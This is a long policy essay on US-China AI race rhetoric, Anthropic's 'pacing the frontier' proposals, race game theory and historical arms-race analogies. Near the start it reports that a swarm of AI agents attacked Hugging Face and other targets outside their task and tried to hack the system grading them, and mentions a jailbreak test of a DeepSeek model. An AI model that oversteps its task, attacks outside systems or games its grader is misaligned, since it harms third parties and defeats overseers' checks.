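Anthropic also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a large gap in protection against misuse, but it is much weaker evidence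 about whether a model might do something dangerous that nobody requested.

The most prominent failure of that second kind came from an American lab. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, treats the incident as a warning to the whole industry and mentions similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

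American companies were ahead of their Chinese competitors when this happened, so being ahead had not made them careful enough. They were also competing with one another, and a national lead does not reduce that pressure. Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". His usual remedy is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good safety practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. In his November essay he admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and encouraging others to do both.

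### The turn to pacing

Amodei changed his mind gradually. In June 2026 Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found it rather convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to want its competitors to pause. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei, several Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed an open letter in July on pacing frontier development.

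In the September essay, Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

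He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab lets a team of independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and anyone can verify it.

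Amodei argued in the essay that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, as quoted by Shultz. If they slowed down by more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He expected those projects to run the risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the projects escaped disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

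To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Later that month, Amodei asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on AI bioweapons, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree on at least that ban.

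In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarized the third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

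Altman has published much less on the subject. In a post on the day of the September essay, he wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He doesn't mention China in it, so he neither repeats nor takes back what he wrote in his 2024 op-ed. He also didn't say how far American companies could slow down before endangering their lead, whereas Amodei gave a rule for this.

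### How much time a lead buys

Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety work, but the rule lets American labs slow down only by the length of their lead. Anthropic estimated in May that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar figure. To get a year or two, the labs would need a longer lead, which explains why a plan to slow down American AI contains so many measures to slow down China's.

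A country also loses its lead if it uses that time to work on safety. Suppose American labs are 18 months ahead and take 18 extra months to make their models safer while China continues at the same pace. They end up with safer models but no lead, in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wanted to avoid. They may think this is worthwhile, but the United States can then no longer use the lead to deter the Chinese military or to bargain in negotiations. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, but that is true only if China slows down too.

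China might slow down without any agreement. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by distilling American models. If so, they would have less to copy when American progress slowed, as Hyams argues, and each month of delay would shrink America's lead by less than a month. Anthropic's account therefore suggests that the United States could slow down by more than Amodei's rule allows. Amodei also wants to stop the distillation, which would put Chinese labs further behind but make their speed depend less on America's.

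A year's head start settles very little by itself, because the outcome also depends on what America does with it. If an American lab builds superintelligence a year before any Chinese lab, China will presumably have it a year later unless somebody intervenes. The United States could attack or sabotage the Chinese effort, which Amodei doesn't propose. It could also spend the year building defenses or use its position to negotiate.

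Anthropic's answer is mainly to negotiate from a large lead, which it expects would let democracies set the rules and give Washington leverage over Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lent this view some support during a summit in Beijing in May 2026, when he said China was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But Bessent represented one side in the negotiations and had a strong incentive to think so. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants to use American leverage but warns that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Anthropic's favorable scenario is close to a permanent lead, so Washington might have to give up some of that lead to get an agreement.

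A large lead could also provoke China. FP Analytics warned in a 2025 report, cited by Bauschard, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression instead. Both could be right at different times, because a lead that America already holds may well deter an attack, while one that it is visibly building gives China a reason to act before it is too late.

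### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but still doesn't want him to be in charge. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, while an evaluator Anthropic invites has no such power.

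Evaluators' pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for those people's jobs. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

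Some of this criticism was unfair to the September essay, in which Amodei called on governments to make other labs accept evaluators too. His November essay answers more of it by proposing laws rather than self-regulation. The laws would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

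Karpf's suspicion that the rules would favor Anthropic is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic would already be doing much of what the law demanded and its competitors would have to catch up. That doesn't make the policies bad, but somebody other than Anthropic should probably decide how fast it may develop AI.

### Would slowing down help China?

Amodei also has to answer people who think that any slowdown helps China. Trump raised this kind of objection in his reply to the September essay. It would be a good objection if the two countries were nearly level and America slowed down alone for a year.

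Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that the companies misread what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. Anthropic's own figures give this view some support. The company cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones despite that shortage, so a large advantage in chips has not so far produced an equally large advantage in models.

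According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him, Amodei answered in November that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills on chips alongside his safety proposals. So he accepts the objection's main premise, that China must not get ahead, but disagrees about how many precautions the United States can take without falling behind.

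Others would give up the lead altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against building superintelligence until someone can do it safely. The paper acknowledges that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry, but considers racing more dangerous. If nobody can yet control superintelligence, as the paper argues, then arriving first has little value, and Amodei's limit on how far to slow down makes no sense. Amodei disagrees mainly because he believes that careful companies can build it safely.

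### How much the companies have conceded

Amodei concedes much to the critics by turning to pacing. He now agrees that competition among American companies is dangerous in itself, that they could go more slowly, and that the United States should try to coordinate with China. In January he thought slowing down was basically impossible. China had not become more reassuring since then, and he changed his mind because of what American AI systems were doing.

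It also counts against a cruder version of the critics' argument, in which anyone who believes in a race with China must want to go as fast as possible. Amodei believes in the race as firmly as ever and thinks it limits how cautious companies can be, but he has still asked his own industry to slow down.

But he has conceded nothing about China. He still expects a Chinese lead to result in military domination, and his essay offers little evidence that Chinese projects would be as reckless as he assumes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter, points out how hard it is to invite a government to negotiate while calling it a "grave danger". He has not answered the critics who say such language makes an agreement less likely.

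Under his rule, American labs may slow down only by the length of their lead, so whoever measures the lead also decides how much time they can spend on safety. An official who thinks China is two months behind will allow a delay of only two months. A lab impatient to release its next model would have a reason to give a low estimate of the lead.

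## How a mistaken belief can start a race, in theory and in history

A wrong estimate of how close China is could make American labs hurry for no reason. The critics go further and argue that a wrong belief about China can make China race too. Political scientists worked out how this might happen long before anyone worried about AI, mostly while studying navies and nuclear weapons.

### Spirals and deterrence

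In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they overlooked how German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British fleet.

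Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't notice it. A government that wants only to defend itself may assume that everyone knows this, and so treat any objection as a sign of guilt. In 1949 a senator suggested to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible's line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. An American who reads every Chinese complaint about chip controls as proof of hostile plans may be making the same mistake.

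In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two ways a government can misjudge a rival. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, summarizes them. In the spiral model, one side threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behavior. The other side gets frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first concludes that it was too mild and threatens more. In the deterrence model, one side mistakenly makes concessions. The other side decides that its threats are working, demands more, and doesn't believe the first side when it finally stands firm.

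Critics of race talk worry about a spiral, while the companies mostly worry about looking weak. According to the handout, threats are safest against a state that knows its own aims are aggressive. Concessions are riskier if they strengthen the other side, because it can then take things it couldn't take before. Allowing exports of advanced chips is a concession of this kind, which helps the companies' case for export controls. But some aggressive states sincerely believe they are the injured party, and conciliation may be safer with them.

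People who know about spirals can also see them where there are none. Jervis writes that British leaders' view of the First World War inclined them in the 1930s to think Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy, which he says "helped destroy Europe," would have suited a Germany that wanted to be left alone.

### A game in which trust matters

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race for the most powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take more risks without getting ahead. A country that races alone gets 3, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. These numbers are invented to show how a belief can change a decision.

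| Payoff to the United States | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, so neither wants to cheat, but each risks being the only one to hold back.

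Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so American officials have to think China is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

If they put the chance at 0.8, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If speeches and op-eds then persuade them that the chance is only 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, although nothing in China has changed.

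China can make the same calculation. Once it sees the United States racing, it gets 2 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so it races. American officials look at China again and conclude that the warnings were right. This is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and it leaves both countries with 2 when they could have had 4. Jervis describes the same process among the hunters. If one hunter voices doubts about the others, they fear that the doubter will leave and become more likely to leave first. That makes leaving more sensible for the doubter too.

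But if 0.6 was the true probability all along, the speeches were a useful warning. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so only evidence about China can show which is true.

Talk can also change the decision without making officials trust China less. Suppose they believe the country would lose its independence if it held back alone, and they value that outcome at −10 instead of 0. They would then hold back only if they were more than 92% sure that China would too, and the original 0.8 would no longer be enough. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. When Americans argued about a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the country could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates believed such a lead made catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could have agreed about what the Soviets were likely to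 do and still recommended opposite policies.

Which outcomes people consider also matters. In a footnote, Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommended building one after comparing what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### A game in which it doesn't

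If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs return to their earlier values, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which beliefs about the rival no longer matter. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, whatever the value of *p*. An American government that was certain of Chinese restraint would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, and one that was certain China would race would get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China reasons in the same way, so both race and end up with 2.

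Many defenders of the companies think this second game describes the actual situation. If the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage, building it alone must be worth more than sharing it. In that case, even if Altman had talked only about curing diseases since 2017, both governments would still have raced once they understood the technology.

But nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to the country that builds it first. Governments have to guess, and they get much of their information from the people who are trying to build it. An official who thought the prize was 3 and comes to believe it is 5 will favor racing whether or not China can be trusted. So talk of a winner-take-all contest can persuade both countries that they are in the second game when they are in the first. A smaller exaggeration can also be enough to start a race. If officials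 think the prize is 3.6, they need to be about 83% confident that China will hold back, so 80% confidence is again too low.

Some people who follow China closely doubt that the prize is so large. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology. Wang thinks Chinese labs are close enough behind to follow an American lab to superintelligence, so America would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage immediately. Another Lowy Institute article assumes that the winner would take all, and concludes that both governments would race even if they knew the technology was unsafe, because everyone would share in a disaster but only the winner would gain supremacy.

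That conclusion depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a country that races alone has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing. A prize of 5 is then worth 3.5 on average. If the other payoffs stay the same, holding back makes sense again for a country that is more than 80% confident its rival will hold back too. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore make trust useful again.

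Countries can also avoid racing in the second game in other ways. Each would give up the option of racing if the other had to give it up too, so an enforceable agreement would help both. Jervis adds that players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, since anyone who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. Breaking a large bargain into small steps also helps, because nobody gains much from cheating on any one of them. A belief in decisive strategic advantage weakens this incentive to cooperate, because a country that expects to win permanently has no reason to care about the next round.

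Jervis's analysis also bears on Anthropic's hope of negotiating from a large lead. A state with a comfortable margin can wait to see what its rival does before it reacts. But if it is safe only because it is much stronger than everyone else, its strength frightens them, and they arm. A state is in the best position when it can survive being cheated but can't use what keeps it safe to threaten others.

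### When someone wants a fight

Real governments don't know what their rivals want. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, built a model in which each leader knows how much they would lose by acting aggressively, but their rival doesn't. A few leaders, the hawks, would lose so little that they will attack or arm whatever the other side does. Most would stay peaceful if they were sure the other side would too. But leaders who are almost hawks arm in case they face a hawk, slightly more peaceful ones arm in case they face an almost-hawk, and so on.

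Suppose leaders' costs of being aggressive are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A leader gains 1 from being aggressive toward a peaceful rival and loses 9 from staying peaceful when the rival is aggressive. One leader in ten is a true hawk, but Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that half of all leaders will be aggressive. If the loss rises above 10, every leader will be.

In a version of the model where people can talk, the two leaders can avoid conflict almost entirely if they can exchange messages and have little to gain from exploiting a peaceful rival. But a third party who likes conflict can cause one with a public hawkish statement. Both leaders know what this person wants, and both would be better off if they could ignore the statement, but each expects the other to react to it. Some critics hope that exposing the companies' financial interests will make their warnings harmless, but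 this result suggests it may not.

AI executives only loosely resemble the provocateur in the model, who comes from one of the two countries and knows how its leader is inclined, so that the other country learns something from the provocation. Beijing learns little about Washington from an op-ed by Altman unless it thinks he has inside knowledge of what officials will do. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a related paper by Baliga and Sjöström, also shows that a hawk can stir up conflict this way only if aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to be aggressive. If aggression makes the other side back down, the hawk's message has no effect. It also has no effect on leaders who would race anyway.

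### Why knowing the score can make racers careless

Racing can make AI more dangerous even when it doesn't bring in a new competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams that can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

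The teams also have a level of enmity toward each other, ranging from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

As one would expect, more enmity between teams increases the danger, and in most cases so does a larger number of teams. Surprisingly, information also increases it. With two completely hostile teams and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

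A team that can see its rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. In the model, when the teams are completely hostile and know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it chose a higher one, the runner-up could drop its own precautions and overtake it. Amodei's rule for slowing down is very similar. The model therefore supports Anthropic's claim that a big lead leaves room for safety.

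The model also suggests why a false alarm could be dangerous. All the information in it is true, but a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was close would cut precautions just as if the rival really were close. Officials or executives who exaggerate Chinese progress could therefore make American AI less safe, even if nobody in China heard them.

The other two influences, enmity and the number of teams, have large effects. If the same two well-informed teams were half as hostile, the risk would fall from 42% to 23%. With five fully hostile teams instead of two, it would rise to 67%. Describing a rival's success as the end of freedom probably increases enmity. The number of teams depends more on investors than on such talk, and the United States has several frontier labs of its own.

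None of this is a good argument against inspections, because the dangerous information in the model is about how capable the teams are, whereas inspectors could check how careful they are. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether openness and speed would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners.

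### The German atomic bomb

Several historical cases can help test whether governments behave like the players in these models. The essay *Are you really in a race?* describes how the United States rushed to build the atomic bomb, and later to close a supposed missile gap, because of mistaken beliefs about its enemy. The AGI program that the US-China commission recommended in 2024 was named after the bomb effort, the Manhattan Project.

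Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and many other scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. German physicists were working on one, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). Albert Speer, who ran German armaments, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Manhattan Project was just getting under way when Hitler made his decision, and by 1944 it was using 0.4% of American GDP.

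According to the Bulletin, the scientists were nonetheless "surely right" to go ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. Their fear was reasonable, though it turned out to be wrong. Continuing the program later is harder to defend. By the end of 1944 it was clear to people inside the project that Germany would not have a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but hardly anyone else did. The program continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and three months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

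Germany never took up the race, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the American effort did help the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, sooner than it could have without the secrets its spies stole from the project. Hyams's argument about distillation is similar, since a Chinese lab can copy only what an American lab has already built.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the stakes. The United States was at war with a government that had conquered much of Europe, so underestimating Germany's progress toward a bomb might have been fatal. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article that quotes Wang, points out that being first with the bomb mattered in that war, while coming second or third made less difference during the Cold War. AI is also easier to observe. Nobody in Chicago could inspect a German reactor in 1942, but anyone can download a DeepSeek model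 and test it. Such tests show how good Chinese AI is, but not what the Chinese government plans to do with it.

### The missile gap

The missile gap is a closer match, because it happened in peacetime and in public. In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union began testing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

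*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memo, records what each part of the government predicted in 1960. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the official estimate of September 1961, made after much better intelligence came in.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
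|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, made in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, made in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, made in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at the time, later wrote that the September estimate found exactly four Soviet missiles, and the Bulletin repeats the figure. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, although it allows that the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, so the missile gap was in America's favor.

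The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates and kept giving them after the others had changed their minds. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Each service's estimate favored its own budget, though that doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth, so the Americans' assumptions were probably at fault as well as their evidence. The Soviets also contributed to the mistake, since a country can help start a race against itself by boasting about weapons it doesn't have. According to the September estimate, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

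The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the shock of Soviet achievements in missiles and space, and public comparisons between what the Soviets might build and what America planned to build. The agency was defending its own record, but its point about the comparisons is a good one. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the gap had been very prominent in the campaign. He understood only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced different estimates.

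The United States then built far more than 40 missiles. By September 1967, it had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*). Most of this came after the government knew the gap was imaginary. As with the atomic bomb, the false belief helped start a build-up that then continued without it.

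It is much less clear whether the Soviets were responding. According to a later American estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, they had 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers in October 1963. These belonged to 18 complexes, all begun before December 1961, when most of the American missiles did not yet exist. The large Soviet expansion came afterward. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* cited an October 1966 finding that the Soviets had sped up the deployment of two newer missiles. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the transcript of a 1968 broadcast, reported that they had more than doubled their land-based ICBMs in 1967, to over 700, and were by then about level with America's 1,000.

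Those dates are consistent with a Soviet reaction to the American build-up or to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They are also consistent with the Soviets having always wanted several hundred missiles, as the September 1961 estimate assumed, and waiting for a model worth building in bulk. McNamara believed in what he called an "action-reaction phenomenon". In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that if America built heavy missile defenses, the Soviets would build more missiles to overcome them.

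The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that he wrongly assumed Soviet planners thought like Americans. From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on defending its airspace than on weapons that could strike the United States, which would be surprising if it were trying to match its rival missile for missile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) similarly disputes the idea that other countries will stop building nuclear weapons if America does.

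So a false belief clearly changed American policy, but it is doubtful how much that policy then influenced the Soviets. Critics of AI race talk need to show both that the talk changes what the US does and that China responds.

Better intelligence could settle the argument about missiles because analysts could look for launch sites, but a data center training a dangerous model looks like one answering customers' questions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited by the Bulletin, thinks AI advances are also fairly easy to fake, so one country could tempt others into spending heavily to match an ability that doesn't exist. An imaginary AI gap might therefore last longer than the missile gap did.

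### The Soviet biological weapons program

People who think that races are often imaginary like to cite the bomb and the missile gap. The Soviet biological weapons program is a better example for the companies. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling them and came into force in 1975.

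During those years the Soviets greatly expanded their own program. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid much of the work. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992.

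The United States publicly gave up its biological weapons, and its leaders had not been warning of a biological arms race that the country had to win, but the Soviet Union still built more. This history is evidence against expecting China to relax as soon as Americans stop talking about a race.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, offered one explanation. He wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their program better. If he was right, this time the Soviets were the ones racing an imaginary opponent. As the stag hunt predicts, American restraint did not reassure the Soviets because it didn't make them think America was more likely to be holding back, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have persuaded them.

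Soviet leaders may also have seen an advantage in being the only country with such weapons. That would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a believable American promise would not have changed their decision. Inspections might have been enough for people who doubted Nixon, but leaders who wanted a monopoly would also have needed to fear some penalty.

The comparison with AI is again imperfect. Nixon gave up little, because the United States kept its nuclear weapons and its military had limited use for biological weapons. American companies would lose enormous sums by giving up frontier AI, which might make their restraint more convincing. The Soviets could hide their work in ordinary-looking laboratories, while the largest AI models need huge data centers full of specialized chips, which are easier to find even if it is hard to tell what they are being used for.

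Most critics of race talk want American companies and officials to describe China differently, not to renounce AI. That is a much smaller step than Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, which Alibek's colleagues didn't believe. If Chinese leaders are as suspicious as those colleagues were, milder speeches will do little to reassure them unless they can also check what the American labs are doing.

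## What the Chinese government wants from AI

Many American arguments about AI depend on a guess about Beijing. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument: America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Derek Thompson, a journalist, has heard many clever people defend American strategy on such grounds just after admitting that they are not experts on China.

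Outsiders have to infer what Chinese leaders want from AI by comparing what they say, what they write into plans, what they fund and whether they have given anyone the job of building AGI. A government can compete hard in AI, for better factories, exports and weapons, without racing to AGI, which would mean organizing itself to get there first. American companies often present evidence of competition as proof of a race, as OpenAI did in its 2025 submission to the White House.

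### One phrase, two translations

The Chinese phrase usually translated as AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence." In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, the writer Johanna Costigan explains that the Chinese term describes what a tool can be used for. American definitions of AGI usually describe an intelligence like a human's. A chatbot that can translate a letter and debug a program is arguably general-purpose already, but few people in Silicon Valley would call it AGI.

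But Chinese officials may sometimes intend the stronger meaning. Chinese researchers who want to build humanlike minds use the same phrase, and it appears in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded laboratory. Readers have to work out the meaning from context each time.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had not used the term before, and it can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, discussed the statement in early 2025 in a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic points out that party newspapers usually explain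 short announcements like this one. A couple of months after the meeting, a People's Daily op-ed cited it and distinguished specialized AI from general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks and which the op-ed described as being at an early stage. The leaders were probably thinking of systems like ChatGPT.

The Believer answers that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must have discussed the stronger meaning too. The Believer also cites Gao Wen, who runs a national laboratory and once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in the People's Daily that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong" and was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". His op-ed shows that someone with access to Xi talks about AI much as Alexandr Wang does, though an adviser's op-ed isn't a government decision.

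### The plans, from 2017 to 2026

According to the OECD's page *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, the State Council's 2017 plan called for China's AI industry to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025, as milestones toward the plan's 2030 goal.

Two passages in the plan give some support to the view that it is more than a plan for industrial growth. According to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, one of its principles is to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on major AI projects. The plan also lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence" among the theories that researchers should work on. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) uses this phrase as important evidence that China is in a race for AGI. But the Chinese term is again 通用人工智能, and a participant in the LessWrong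 discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* cites an article arguing that "general-purpose" is the better translation in the 2017 plan as well.

Officials' next actions are more informative than the wording. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, they favored facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. They also announced an AI "megaproject", which spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects.

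In August 2025, a few weeks after the White House promised to win the AI race, China's State Council published the AI Plus initiative, a plan for spreading AI through industry, science and government. Its targets for integrating AI into six key areas of the economy and society are 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't mention AGI. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs, notes that it doesn't mention competition or the United States either, but warns readers not to take such documents at face value. The targets make sense for a technology that will spread over many years, as electricity did, but would be strange priorities for a government that expected superintelligence before 2030.

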